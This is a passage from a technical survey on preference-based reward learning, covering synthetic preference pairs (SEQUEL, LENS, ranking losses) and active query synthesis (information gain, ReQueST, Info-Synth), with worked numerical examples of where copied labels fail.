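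This bound is hard to use in practice because $m$, $L$ and $e$ are unknown. A person's answer indicates that $m$ is probably positive but not how large it is. The steepest rate of change depends on the true reward between the two clips, which the program is meant to learn.

A tiny step makes the label less likely to be wrong, but produces a near-copy of a pair already in the training data. If the reward model is linear in the latent space, an interpolated pair adds no new information, however large the step, because its latent difference points in the same direction as the original pair's. Training on it has the same kind of effect as training on the human's answer a second time.

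Interpolation can help only because reward networks are not linear. After training on an answer about passes at 1.5 and 0.5 metres, a network could still assign almost any reward to passes at 1.4 or 0.6 metres. New pairs between the judged ones discourage arbitrary bumps in the learned reward. Marta and colleagues presumably mean this when they say that variation makes the learned reward more robust, so long as it does not depart from "the original human's intents". But where people's true preferences do contain a bump or a sudden drop, the same pairs will train the model to smooth it away.

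### The robot that no longer fits through the door

A robot approaching a doorway makes a good test. Getting through is worth 1, stopping safely in front is worth 0, and hitting the frame is worth −1. In clip A, the robot drives through with 2 cm to spare on its left. In clip B, it stops a metre short of the wall, 40 cm to the left of A's path. A person judging the two clips prefers A.

If the decoder roughly averages the positions in the two clips, moving A 10% of the way towards B shifts its path 4 cm to the left. The robot has only 2 cm of room, so A′ hits the door frame. B′ stops slightly farther forward and to the right, still safely in front of the wall. The reward is now −1 for A′ and 0 for B′, which reverses the order. A person would prefer A′ with probability only 0.269, but the copied label still marks A′ as better, so the reward model learns that hitting a door frame is better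 than stopping.

The robot would still fit with a step below 5%, but a program could find that limit only if it had information about the frame's position and relevance. The reward falls by 2 at a single point on the line, so no finite $L$ describes it and the bound above does not apply.

If the VAE has seen many clean passes and no collisions, it may instead decode the in-between point as another clean pass, in which case the label is correct. Or it may produce a path that runs straight through the frame. Such a path is physically impossible, which is a separate problem from whether its label is correct.

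The filter may not catch the mistake. Suppose three reward networks score the new pair at different stages of training, and the program discards pairs on which they disagree:

| What the networks have learned | Predicted chance that A′ wins | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the frame yet | 0.71, 0.69, 0.65 | Kept, with a wrong label |
| Some have learned to avoid it | 0.69, 0.45, 0.29 | Discarded |
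| All have learned to avoid it | 0.27, 0.29, 0.25 | Kept, with a wrong label |

In the first row, the networks agree because none of them has been trained on a collision, so they all give A′ nearly the same reward as A. In the last row, the networks all predict the correct preference, but a filter that checks only for disagreement among them still accepts the wrong label. Training on that label undoes some of what they have learned. Rejecting predictions close to 0.5 would work no better here, because the predictions in both rows are about equally far from 0.5.

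The program could also discard new pairs when the networks' prediction doesn't match the copied label. That would remove the pair in the last row, but not the one in the first. It would also discard pairs made from answers that contradicted the reward model's predictions. If the model wrongly scores slow, close passes highest and a person corrects it, the program will reject every new pair based on that correction. The correction will remain in the training data as a single answer, while the program adds new pairs based on answers that the model already predicted.

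### A loser that improves, and differences that never separate

The order can also flip because the losing clip gets better. For example, a robot arm might have to push a cup to a mark near the edge of a table. In clip A it barely moves the cup, and in clip B it pushes the cup a little too far and off the table. A person would probably prefer A. But shortening B's push by 10% may leave the cup exactly on the mark, while lengthening A's push still leaves it well short. The shortened version, B′, is then the best of the four clips, but the program still labels it the loser.

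This kind of error may be worse for learning than the one with the door, because it penalises the behaviour the person wants most. It is also likely to be fairly common, since an agent learning a task with a narrow target produces many near misses, and people tend to reject them when failure has serious consequences. The risk is much lower for a steady gait, because a walk that is 10% less like a stumble is usually a slightly better walk.

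Even with correct labels, interpolated pairs cannot show which of two differences explains a preference when the two occur together. In the delivery robot's judged pair, the preferred pass was both slower and farther away. Suppose the speeds were 0.5 and 1.5 metres per second and the distances were 1.5 and 0.5 metres. After a 10% step, the speeds are 0.6 and 1.4 and the distances are 1.4 and 0.6. The preferred clip is still both slower and more distant, as it will be for every step below 50%. If the reward model has wrongly credited slowness, the new pairs will all seem to confirm it. A single new clip of a quick pass at 1.5 metres would be more useful here than any number of interpolated pairs, if a person judged it.

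Holk, one of SEQUEL's authors, raises a related limitation in his thesis. He groups interpolation with query selection as methods that get more out of preferences without extra human effort, but notes that neither overcomes how little information a preference contains. A person who prefers a clip appears to prefer all of it, which can lead the reward model to credit the wrong part. He therefore proposes two methods that ask people for more information. In one, they explain their choice in words, and a language model works out which parts they preferred. An explanation such as "it kept its distance" would settle the delivery robot's problem. In the other, they highlight the good and bad parts of a trajectory.

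### How well interpolation works in practice

Marta and colleagues compared SEQUEL with recent semi-supervised methods for preference-based reinforcement learning. They report that the generated pairs stayed close to those people labelled, and that the learned reward generalised better without further human answers. They also tested the method with people in simulated social navigation, where a robot must move around people acceptably.

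Social navigation is a sensible place to try interpolation because people's comfort with a passing robot probably changes gradually with its distance and speed, so most interpolated pairs should keep their order. Bumping into somebody is the exception, as in the door frame example. Good results in social navigation would be weak evidence that interpolation works for tasks such as inserting a plug or grasping an egg, where a few millimetres separate success from failure.

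The most direct test of a copied label is to show the new pair to the person who judged the old one. People sometimes contradict themselves when they see the same pair twice, so disagreement is evidence against copied labels only if it happens more often than these contradictions do.

Research on training policies from fixed datasets gives another reason to be cautious about the generated segments. *Improving Generalization and Robustness in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Boundary-Aware Data Augmentation* (2026) compares several ways of altering recorded data, including plain mixup. On a dataset cut to 10% of its size, plain mixup made an existing offline algorithm perform worse, which the paper attributes to randomly interpolated samples straying from the true distribution of the data. Scaling the states by a random factor or adding noise to them usually helped.

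Interpolating in a learned space did not always solve the problem. Mixup in a *Koopman subspace*, a learned space in which the system's motion is approximately linear, did better than plain mixup and usually beat the unaltered algorithm. Mixup in a network's internal representation had some success with data from a random policy but, according to the paper, may otherwise be severely unstable. The Koopman space is designed to capture how the system moves, whereas a standard VAE is trained to reconstruct its input. None of these experiments used preference labels, so they help show whether interpolated data are realistic, but not whether a person's choice would carry over to them.

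### Targets that shrink with the distance

A different loss function can deal with the overconfidence of copied labels. In *A Ranking Game for Imitation Learning*, Sikchi, Saran and colleagues (2022) train an agent to imitate an expert through a two-player game. The reward player looks for a reward function that agrees with a set of rankings between behaviours. The policy player looks for behaviour that scores well under that function.

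The method always ranks the expert's behaviour above the agent's current behaviour. People can supply more rankings before training, but the method does not query them during training. It can also generate new rankings by interpolating between two behaviours that are already ranked and ranking the results between them.

In place of the Bradley–Terry model, the reward player uses a loss with fixed targets. For a worse behaviour $i$ and a better behaviour $j$, it is

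$$L_k = \mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim i}\big[(r(s,a) - 0)^2\big] + \mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim j}\big[(r(s,a) - k)^2\big].$$

Every state and action in the worse behaviour should have a reward of 0, and every one in the better behaviour a reward of $k$. A gap between these rewards that is too wide raises the loss as much as one that is too narrow by the same amount, whereas with a hard label under the Bradley–Terry model, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. With $k = 1$, a reward of either 1.3 or 0.7 for the better behaviour adds $0.3^2 = 0.09$ to the loss.

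Fixed targets are easy to interpolate. A behaviour 10% of the way from the better to the worse one can have a target of $0.9k$, and one 90% of the way can have a target of $0.1k$. The gap is $0.8k$, as a linear reward would give. Sikchi and colleagues say that this data augmentation makes the reward function smoother, and so easier to train a policy on.

Intermediate targets do not fix a reversed order. If the interpolated robot hits the door frame, its clip still gets a target of $0.9k$, close to the reward for driving through. The method also applies that target to every step in the clip, including the collision.

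The paper proves that when both players have nearly reached an equilibrium, the policy's performance is close to the expert's. Let $\epsilon_\pi$ be how far the policy falls short of the best one for the learned reward, and let $\epsilon_r$ measure how badly the learned reward fits new samples. If the learned reward is at most $R_{\max}$ and the expert's true reward is at most $R^E_{\max}$, the difference in performance is at most

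$$\frac{4R^E_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{(1-\gamma)\,\epsilon_\pi + 4R_{\max}\sqrt{\epsilon_r}}{k}}.$$

The bound is loose. When $k$ and both maximum rewards equal 1, the discount factor is 0.99, the policy player is perfect and $\epsilon_r = 0.0001$, the bound is 80, while the largest possible difference is 100. It also concerns only the game between the agent and the expert, and does not show that the automatically generated rankings are correct.

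The method clearly outperformed earlier imitation methods on several simulated robots. It also learned to turn a pen in a dexterous robot hand from a few recordings of the expert's states, without the expert's actions, which none of the earlier methods tested could do. These results reflect the whole system, including the new loss and the additional rankings, so they cannot be attributed to interpolation alone. The comparison with SEQUEL is also limited because this method has an expert's behaviour at one end of the line. Moving away from behaviour known to be excellent is fairly likely to make it worse, but there is less reason to expect this when a person has merely preferred one clumsy clip to another.

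### LENS: altering language-model responses

Preference data are also scarce in language modelling. *Limited Preference Data?* (2025) introduces LENS, which creates synthetic labelled pairs for training reward models on text. LENS uses embeddings of a language model's responses rather than robot trajectories, and it perturbs latent vectors instead of moving the two members of a pair towards each other.

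An *embedding* here is a list of numbers that represents a response inside the language model. LENS trains a VAE on these embeddings and encodes both responses of a judged pair. It then makes small, controlled changes to the latent vectors and decodes them back into embeddings. Each altered pair keeps the original preference order, so it becomes a new training example for the reward model. LENS saves time mostly by not writing out new responses, whereas the usual method has a language model generate more text, which people or another model must then label.

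Small random changes to each response can reverse the order of a pair, which makes its copied label wrong. Suppose reward is linear, and the changes alter the reward of each response with a standard deviation of 0.5. The difference between the two rewards then varies with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.5^2 + 0.5^2} = 0.71$. A pair with a margin of 2.0 would change order only about 0.2% of the time, but a pair with a margin of 0.2 would do so 39% of the time, so its copied label would be not much better than a coin flip. Interpolation would only reduce that margin to 0.16, without reversing it. However, random changes create contrasts in new directions, which interpolation between two points can't do.

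*Limited Preference Data?* offers a theoretical guarantee that its pairs approximately preserve the original order and improve how well the reward model generalises. A simple calculation, separate from the paper's own theorem, shows what a guarantee about order has to assume. Suppose that moving an embedding by a distance $d$ changes its reward by at most $Ld$. Suppose also that the deliberate change moves each embedding by at most $\rho$, and that imperfect decoding moves it by at most another $\delta$. Each response's reward can then change by no more than $L(\rho + \delta)$, so an original margin of $m$ becomes at least

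$$m - 2L(\rho + \delta).$$

The requirements are the same as for robot clips: a faithful decoder, a reward without abrupt jumps, and a small change. The reward for text can also jump abruptly. For example, adding "not" to a sentence of medical advice can make a good answer dangerous, and if the embedding hardly changes, $L$ has to be very large.

The tests began with only 1,000 judged samples. They compared LENS with generating and labelling more text, and with reward models that train all of a language model's weights, some of them, or just a small network on top of fixed embeddings. Two other baselines created embeddings more simply, one by adding noise directly to the embeddings and the other by drawing new ones from a normal distribution, without the structure that a VAE learns. LENS significantly outperformed text-based augmentation on standard benchmarks, and generated data 18 times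 faster with a model 16,000 times smaller.

The speed advantage does not carry over to robots, because it comes from not having to run a large language model. The more relevant finding is that a reward model can improve by training on decoded vectors that keep their original labels. But language-model embeddings are a much easier case than robot motion, because the network that produces them has already learned from an enormous amount of text to place related meanings near each other. A VAE for robot segments usually learns from one agent's experience.

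LENS also doesn't have to produce anything a person could look at, because its reward model takes embeddings as input. An altered embedding is useful even if no sentence corresponds to it, but there is then nothing to read, so a person can't check a doubtful pair. SEQUEL's decoder, by contrast, produces states and actions, which a program can at least try to render as a clip.

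## Searching a continuous space for the most informative query

Interpolation creates new clips only on the line between two that a person has already judged, but query synthesis by optimisation can search in every direction. It treats a query as a list of adjustable numbers, scores the query with an acquisition function, and changes the numbers until the score stops rising. A person then judges the result. This search could create the long stride that was missing from the walking robot's six clips.

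The adjustable numbers might be a robot's controls, latent vectors or the settings of a controller. Suppose a query consists of two driving clips, each with two controls at ten time steps. That makes 40 numbers, and trying just three values for each would give about $10^{19}$ combinations. The program instead computes how the score changes with each number, adjusts them all slightly to raise the score, and repeats. This leads to a local maximum, which may not be the highest possible score.

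### Removing the most candidate reward functions

The search in Sadigh and colleagues' driving study varied the starting state and two sequences of controls, according to *Batch-Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018), the Stanford ILIAD robotics laboratory's summary of this line of work. The program computes the cars' movements from the controls, so each clip obeys the simulator's dynamics.

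The reward is a weighted sum of features a researcher chose by hand, such as speed and distance from other cars. If $\Phi(\sigma)$ is the list of a segment's features and $w$ is the list of their coefficients, the segment's total reward is $w^\top \Phi(\sigma)$, and learning the reward means finding $w$. The program gives a weight to each of many candidates for $w$. After an answer, it multiplies each candidate's weight by the probability that the candidate assigned to that answer. The total weight lost is the *volume removed*. The best query removes the most volume whichever answer the person gives.

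Suppose, for example, that four candidates have a weight of 0.25 each. Two of them predict that the person will choose the first clip with probability 0.95, and the other two predict this with probability 0.05. If the person chooses the first clip, the first two candidates keep almost all their weight and the other two lose almost all of theirs, for a total loss of 0.5. The opposite answer also removes 0.5. No query can guarantee to remove more than this.

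However, two identical clips get the same score. Every candidate then gives each answer a probability of one half, so either answer halves every weight and removes 0.5 in total, but leaves the candidates' relative likelihoods unchanged. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved that identical clips are a global optimum for a version of volume removal that averages over the possible answers. They argue that the method works in practice only because the search tends to stop at other local optima, some of which are useful queries.

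Even when the clips differ, they may be almost indistinguishable. If a robot could reach for a plate at any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second, and every speed were equally likely to be the person's favourite, volume removal might ask the person to compare 4.9 with 5.1. A correct answer would halve the range of possible favourites, but a person can't see the difference.

### Information gain

Bıyık and colleagues instead maximise the *information gain*, the amount that an answer is expected to reveal about the person's preference. It depends on *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty. If the probability of one of two answers is $P$, the entropy in bits is

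$$H(P) = -P \log_2 P - (1-P)\log_2(1-P),$$

which is 1 for a coin flip and 0 for a certain answer. With $y$ for the answer to query $Q$, the information gain is

$$I(w; y \mid Q) = H(y \mid Q) - \mathbb E_w\big[H(y \mid w, Q)\big].$$

The first term measures the uncertainty about the person's answer. The second measures the average uncertainty that would remain if the person's preference, $w$, were known. Subtracting the second term from the first leaves only the uncertainty that comes from not knowing $w$. The table compares four queries, again using four equally likely candidates.

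| Query | Predicted chance of choosing the first clip | Volume removed at worst | Entropy of the answer | Expected entropy once $w$ is known | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical clips | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Clear contrast | 0.95, 0.95, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Partial contrast | 0.95, 0.50, 0.50, 0.05 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
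| Obvious answer | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |

Volume removal gives the first three queries the same score, because under the Bradley–Terry model it depends only on the average prediction. Information gain favours the clear contrast, where the program can't predict the answer but the person would be fairly sure of it. Ensemble disagreement would also give identical clips a score of zero.

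In simulations of four tasks, including driving and a robot arm reaching past obstacles, information gain learned the reward faster than volume removal. In most of these experiments, Bıyık and colleagues picked the best of 500,000 pairs generated in advance from random actions instead of searching a continuous space. This saved time but limited the choice to behaviour that random actions can produce.

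The program picks each query without planning the later ones, because finding the best whole sequence is computationally intractable. If the queries come from a finite set, choosing them one at a time takes at most $\ln(1/\epsilon)$ times as many queries as the best possible sequence to provide at least $1-\epsilon$ of its information. For 95% of the information, that is $\ln 20 \approx 3$ times as many. This guarantee does not hold if the search for each query stops at a local peak.

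The program can also use information gain to decide when to stop asking questions. Suppose a researcher decides that 0.3 bits of information justify the effort of answering one query. The program should then stop when no remaining query is expected to provide that much. Bıyık and colleagues proved that this rule is optimal, provided the program has found the best remaining query. Later answers partly repeat what earlier ones revealed, so if a query isn't worth the effort now, asking other questions first won't make it so.

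### ReQueST: searching through a learned model

These methods need hand-designed features and known dynamics. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) replaced both with neural networks. Its method, ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimisation), creates trajectories inside a *world model*, a learned model that predicts how the environment responds to actions.

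1. An agent collects trajectories without any human feedback, in these experiments mostly by acting at random.
2. The program trains a generative model on them. One part gives the probability of each starting state, and the other gives the probability of the next state after each state and action.
3. If the states are images, the program also trains a VAE to encode each image as a short latent vector.
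4. The program searches for a sequence of latent states and actions that maximises an acquisition function, and decodes it into a clip.
5. The user labels every step of the clip as good, unsafe or neutral.
6. The program retrains an ensemble of four reward networks on the labels and returns to the search. The user can stop once the reward model seems right.

Users in this method label states rather than compare pairs. Reddy and colleagues note that comparisons could in principle replace the labels. The search would then have to adjust two trajectories together, using an acquisition function that scores the pair.

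The reward networks are classifiers, and the program turns their predictions into a reward. In a car-racing game, a good step is worth 10, a neutral one 0 and an unsafe one −1. If the ensemble assigns a step probabilities of 0.6 for good, 0.3 for neutral and 0.1 for unsafe, the step's reward is $6.0 + 0 - 0.1 = 5.9$.

The VAE here encodes one state at a time, whereas the encoders described earlier mostly compress a whole segment. A trajectory $\tau$ is then a chain of latent states $z_0, \ldots, z_T$ with the actions between them, and the search solves

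$$\tau_{\text{query}} = \arg\max_{z_0, a_0, z_1, \ldots, z_T} \; J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau).$$

$J$ is the acquisition function and $p(\tau)$ is the likelihood of the trajectory under the generative model. Without the likelihood term, the search could choose consecutive states that no action connects, such as a car on the road in one frame and in a field in the next. The weight $\lambda$ determines how strongly the search avoids such jumps.

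### Four reasons to show someone a clip

ReQueST produces one trajectory for each of four acquisition functions in every round.

**Uncertainty.** The program looks for steps on which the four networks disagree. It computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence of each network's prediction from the mean prediction, then averages the four results. This average equals the entropy of the mean prediction minus the mean entropy of the separate predictions, which is the information gain from labelling that step when the four networks are the candidate reward functions.

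To make a **high-reward query**, the program generates the behaviour that the reward model currently rates highest. If that behaviour is actually poor, the user's label corrects the model before any agent can exploit the mistake. In a simple navigation task, the first such queries landed in a far corner, well past the goal, because the model had extrapolated too far from labels showing that states up and to the right were better. Labelling the corner as neutral corrected this.

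**Low reward.** The program generates the behaviour that the model predicts will have the lowest reward. An agent seeking high reward seldom produces examples of dangerous behaviour, so these clips balance the training data. In the racing game, leaving out this acquisition function hurt performance more than leaving out any other.

**Novelty.** The program moves the trajectory's latent states away from those that already have labels. This is useful before the reward model has learned enough for its predictions or disagreements to be informative. In the racing game, this produced clips of a car standing still, because nearly all the existing data showed cars in motion.

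The main tests used simulated users. In the navigation task, the agent trained in one corner of a square, near the goal, but started its final test in the opposite corner, near a trap. ReQueST could create queries anywhere in the square, and its reward model learned to classify every unsafe state correctly. Methods limited to queries about trajectories performed in the training environment learned nothing about the trap, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

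Reddy and colleagues set up the task to make real trajectories insufficient, so the size of that difference is weak evidence about ordinary tasks. When they tested the reward models in the original training environment, labels on real trajectories worked at least as well as labels on synthetic ones. Synthetic queries did help in the racing game, where training and test conditions were the same, mainly because the real trajectories were repetitive and rarely showed the car leaving the road.

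### Trading realism for information

A small invented example shows the effect of the weight $\lambda$. Suppose the search has found three driving clips:

| Clip | $J$ | $\log p$ | Score at $\lambda = 0$ | At $\lambda = 0.01$ | At $\lambda = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving along the road | 0.2 | −10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | **−1.8** |
| Drifting to the edge of the road | 0.6 | −14 | 0.60 | **0.46** | −2.2 |
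| Car blurring into the grass | 0.9 | −60 | **0.90** | 0.30 | −11.1 |

The program selects the informative clip that still looks like driving only when likelihood has the middle weight. With no weight on likelihood, it picks a clip that a person may not be able to interpret, and with a high weight, it picks an ordinary drive that reveals little.

Reddy and colleagues varied the weight in three domains, and the best setting was different in each:

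| Domain | Best setting | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Intermediate | The test used digits that were absent from the initial training environment |
| Navigation | Zero | The trap lay outside the region the agent normally visited |
| Car racing | Highest | Training and test conditions were the same |

For navigation, the researchers tested only the two extreme weights, and they had designed the task so that a weight of zero should perform best. At the highest weight, the program adjusts only the actions and uses the world model to compute each later state, rather than treating those states as free variables.

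In the racing game, when the program could adjust all the latent states, the likelihood term did not make the clips comprehensible, even at high values of $\lambda$. The clips became easier to understand when each one began from a real recorded state and the program could alter later states only by choosing among outcomes possible under the world model. Restricting what the search could change therefore worked better than penalising unrealistic results.

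A simulated user supplied the labels, so these experiments show how realism affects the learned reward, but not how often a person would have been unable to answer a query.

### ReQueST with human contractors

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) later tested the method with people in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*. The agent had to eat three apples in a three-dimensional arena, which it saw through a first-person camera. In one version the agent could fall off the edge, and in another it had to avoid touching a pair of blocks.

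The human work had three parts:

| Task | People | Output | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring the arena safely, to train the world model | 20 | 15,000 trajectories | 160 person-hours |
| Rating clips generated from random actions | 1 | 500 ratings | 8 person-hours |
| Rating clips created by optimisation | 1 | 200 ratings | 2 person-hours |

The raters drew *reward sketches*, curves that show how good each moment of a clip is on a scale from −1 to 1, so they did not compare pairs here either. For the last 200 clips, the program adjusted the actions to maximize the predicted reward in half of them and minimize it in the rest. It did not use the uncertainty or novelty scores.

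The agent trained with ReQueST ate an average of two of the three apples at the cliff edge. An agent acting at random ate one and fell in about half its attempts. A standard reinforcement learning agent trained on the true reward ate all three, but fell more than 900 times before it learned to stay away from the edge. Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, all of them mistakes by the contractors who explored the arena. When Rahtz and colleagues removed every trajectory with a fall and repeated the procedure, the final agent was about as safe.

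These results show that a person can rate clips from a learned model well enough to train a useful agent. They are weaker evidence that optimising the clips helped. Performance levelled off at about 250 of the 700 sketches, so many of the ratings seem to have added little. The reward also included a hand-written bonus for making an apple disappear. Without it, the best strategy would have been to stand beside an apple and never eat it.

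The agent did much worse when the team replaced the sketches with the original good, unsafe and neutral labels, barely managing to eat one apple. Only about 10 of the first 500 clips showed an apple being eaten, so the labels provided very few examples of success. Sketches could also reward the agent for getting closer to an apple.

Rahtz and colleagues also point out that ReQueST relies partly on states that are nearly unsafe. A person can mark an agent down as it approaches a cliff edge. But a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor can go from safe to unsafe almost at once, with few nearly unsafe states in between for a person to mark down. The touched glass is a similar case.

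Most of the work came before anyone rated a clip. The 160 hours of exploration make sense if mistakes in the real environment are dangerous or if many later tasks can use the same world model, but not if the only goal is to reduce the number of answers needed for one task.

### A model in which distant pairs are hard to compare

ReQueST needs many small steps to find a good query. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues, 2026) derives most of the answer directly. Its method, Info-Synth, maximises information gain to create pairs for people to compare.

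It assumes that every item is a point in a given latent space and that the person has an *ideal point* $w$ in the same space. Of two items $p$ and $q$, the person prefers the one closer to $w$. A common version of the Bradley–Terry model makes the probability of choosing $p$ depend on the difference in squared distance:

$$P(p \succ q) = \Phi\big(k\,[\lVert w-q\rVert^2 - \lVert w-p\rVert^2]\big),$$

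where $\Phi$ is now the logistic function and $k$ sets how reliable the answers are. Under this formula, moving the two items farther apart can make the answer almost certain. Nadagouda and colleagues argue that people lose any common basis for comparison when items are too different. Their own model divides the difference by a term that grows with the distances:

$$P(p \succ q) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\lVert w-q\rVert^2 - \lVert w-p\rVert^2}{\sigma_0\sqrt{\lVert w-q\rVert^4 + \lVert w-p\rVert^4}}\right).$$

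The noise level $\sigma_0$ is higher for less reliable answers. Suppose the ideal point is at 1 on a line, and the two items are at $r$ and $-r$. The item at $r$ is always closer. With $k = 1$ and $\sigma_0 = 0.25$, the two models predict that the person will choose it with these probabilities:

| $r$ | Bradley–Terry | Info-Synth's model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.510 | 0.528 |
| 0.1 | 0.599 | 0.750 |
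| 1 | 0.982 | 0.982 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.750 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.528 |

The items are nearly the same when $r$ is small, while a large $r$ means they differ greatly from each other but are almost equally far from what the person wants. Two of the walking robot's six clips, one of it lying still and one of it flailing on its back, are an example of a pair with a large $r$.

### Where Info-Synth places the pair

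After each answer, the program updates a probability distribution over the ideal point. Suppose this distribution is roughly normal, with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The derivation then has three steps.

**The midpoint is the current estimate.** The first term of the information gain, the entropy of the answer, is highest when both answers are equally likely. Info-Synth achieves this by placing the items on opposite sides of the mean, at $p = \mu + x$ and $q = \mu - x$. If the ideal point is at $\mu + s$, the formula becomes

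$$P(p \succ q) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{4\,x^\top s}{\sigma_0\sqrt{2(\lVert s\rVert^2 + \lVert x\rVert^2)^2 + 8(x^\top s)^2}}\right).$$

Replacing $s$ with $-s$ reverses the sign inside $\Phi$ and swaps the two probabilities. Under the normal distribution, $s$ and $-s$ are equally likely, so the average probability is exactly 0.5. Some pairs with other midpoints are also balanced, so this choice is sufficient but not necessary.

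**The most informative direction for $x$ is the one with the greatest uncertainty.** The second term is low when the person's answer would be nearly certain, which happens when the fraction inside $\Phi$ is far from zero. For a fixed distance between the items, the fraction's size grows with $|x^\top s|$, which measures how far the ideal point lies from the mean along the direction of $x$. The ideal point lies farthest from the mean, on average, along the distribution's direction of greatest spread, which is the principal eigenvector $v_1$ of $\Sigma$. So $x = r v_1$ for some length $r$.

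**A one-dimensional search finds the separation.** For a given ideal point, the fraction is largest when $r$ equals that point's distance from the mean, $\lVert s \rVert$. This distance is unknown, but the average of its square is the sum of the variances, $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)$, so the search starts at $r = \sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)}$ and adjusts $r$ to minimise the expected entropy. An approximate formula makes the best separation independent of $\sigma_0$, but Nadagouda and colleagues search for it because they found that it depends on the noise in practice.

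Suppose the latent space has two dimensions, the mean is $(0, 0)$ and the variances are 4 and 1. The first axis has the greater variance, so the pair lies along it. The search starts at $r = \sqrt{4+1} = 2.24$, which gives $p = (2.24, 0)$ and $q = (-2.24, 0)$.

The information can be calculated by hand if the normal distribution is replaced with four equally likely ideal points at $(\pm 2, \pm 1)$, which have the same mean and variances. With $\sigma_0 = 0.25$, the person's answer matches the side the ideal point is on with probability 0.977, and the information gain is 0.84 bits. Placing the same pair along the second axis reduces the gain to 0.56 bits, and changing $r$ to either 0.5 or 10 instead reduces it to 0.48. All four points lie 2.24 from the mean, so the starting value is already the best separation. In a normal distribution the distances vary, so the search still has to adjust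 the separation.

If the person chooses $p$, the mean moves to about $(1.91, 0)$. The variance along the first axis drops from 4 to 0.35, while the variance along the second stays at 1. The next pair therefore differs along the second axis, with items at about $(1.91, 1.16)$ and $(1.91, -1.16)$ before the search adjusts them. The items move closer together as the program becomes more certain.

### When the nearest stored items make a poor pair

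A program may be unable to create the ideal items, for instance because the latent space has no decoder. It can use the nearest stored item to each one instead, but the comparison between the stored items can be quite different from the intended one, even when each item is close to its target.

Suppose a program wants $(2.24, 0)$ and $(-2.24, 0)$ but has only four stored items:

| Stored pair | Distance of each item from its target | Information gain |
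|---|---|---|
| $(0.5, 1.5)$ and $(-0.5, -1.5)$ | 2.29 | 0.42 |
| $(2.2, 2.4)$ and $(-2.2, 2.4)$ | 2.40 | 0.68 |

The nearest-item rule picks the first pair. Its items have shifted in opposite directions, so they now differ mostly along the second axis, where the program is less uncertain. The items in the second pair are farther from their targets, but both have moved upwards, so they still differ along the first axis and provide more information.

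Nadagouda and colleagues propose two ways to choose a stored pair as a whole. *Pair M-dist* measures how quickly the information falls as the two items move away from the ideal positions. With $\Delta z$ for the combined shift of both items and $M$ for the negative of the matrix of second derivatives at the ideal pair, the loss is approximately

$$\Delta I \approx \tfrac12\, \Delta z^\top M\, \Delta z.$$

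In the example, moving both ideal items up by 1 lowers the information gain by 0.03 bits, while moving one up and the other down by 1 lowers it by 0.05 bits. Plain distance would treat the two changes as equal. The program uses the formula to keep a fraction of the stored pairs, calculates their information gain directly, and selects the best pair.

The second derivatives are expensive to compute in a space with many dimensions. *Pair Opt-dist* therefore filters pairs with a simpler score, which adds up how far a pair's midpoint is from the estimate and how far its difference is from the ideal difference $2rv_1$:

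$$\eta = \sum_i \frac{(b_i - \mu_i)^2}{\Sigma_{ii}} + c\,\lVert (p-q) - 2r v_1\rVert^2.$$

Here $b$ is the midpoint, and lower scores are better. The constant $c$ is $0.1d/\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)$ in $d$ dimensions, so the midpoint usually affects the score most. As a result, the filter can rank a less informative pair ahead of a more informative one. In the table, the first stored pair scores 0.84 and the second scores 5.76, although the second is more informative. The program should therefore keep a generous share of the pairs for the direct calculation.

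### Results, including robot controller tuning

On artificial data, Info-Synth located the ideal point more accurately than random synthesis. It also beat an earlier synthesis method when answers were noisy, and the two did about equally well when answers were nearly perfect. The earlier method was not designed for Info-Synth's response model, so the comparison favours Info-Synth. In four dimensions, creating queries also did better than choosing the best pair from 500 stored items.

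With only 100 stored items in ten dimensions, Pair M-dist did as well as calculating the information gain of every pair, and took less time. A method that considered several near neighbours of each ideal item stopped improving after a while. With 500 items, it had done as well as the others, so the problem with nearest items seems to be worst when the collection is sparse.

The paper also used human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. Three people had each recorded between 837 and 1,874 comparisons, and the program tried to predict each person's choices from as few answers as possible. Pair Opt-dist was about as accurate as checking every available pair and chose its queries much faster. The experiment tested only query selection, because the program never wrote a new summary.

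The robot experiment did synthesise its queries. A simulated wheeled robot had to follow a curved path. Its controller had three *gains*, numbers that set how strongly it corrected errors in the robot's position along the path, its position across the path and its heading. Info-Synth searched over the logarithms of these gains, so that doubling a gain counted as the same change whether it started at 1 or at 10. For each query, it created two sets of gains, and the simulator produced the path the robot took with each set.

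Info-Synth reached the lowest tracking error in every experiment, across different paths and starting errors. Choosing from a pool of sampled gains sometimes did about as well, but required evaluating many candidate pairs for each query.

A scripted teacher, rather than a person, compared the paths by how closely they followed the target, making random mistakes when two paths had similar errors. The teacher was no less reliable when the paths were very different, so good performance here does not support the assumption that people find such pairs hard to compare.

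Controller tuning suits Info-Synth unusually well. The search covers only three numbers, and the simulator can turn almost any combination of them into a path. An ideal point also makes sense for a gain, because correcting too weakly leaves the robot off course and correcting too strongly can make it jittery.

Robot clips in a VAE's latent space satisfy these conditions less well. If a person always wants the robot to go faster, there may be no ideal point within the range of recorded behaviour. Info-Synth takes the latent space as given, so it does not correct a space that places a clip of the robot touching a glass beside one of a near miss. Unlike ReQueST, it also has no likelihood term to discourage it from choosing points that decode into impossible movements.

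## Keeping generated trajectories physically possible

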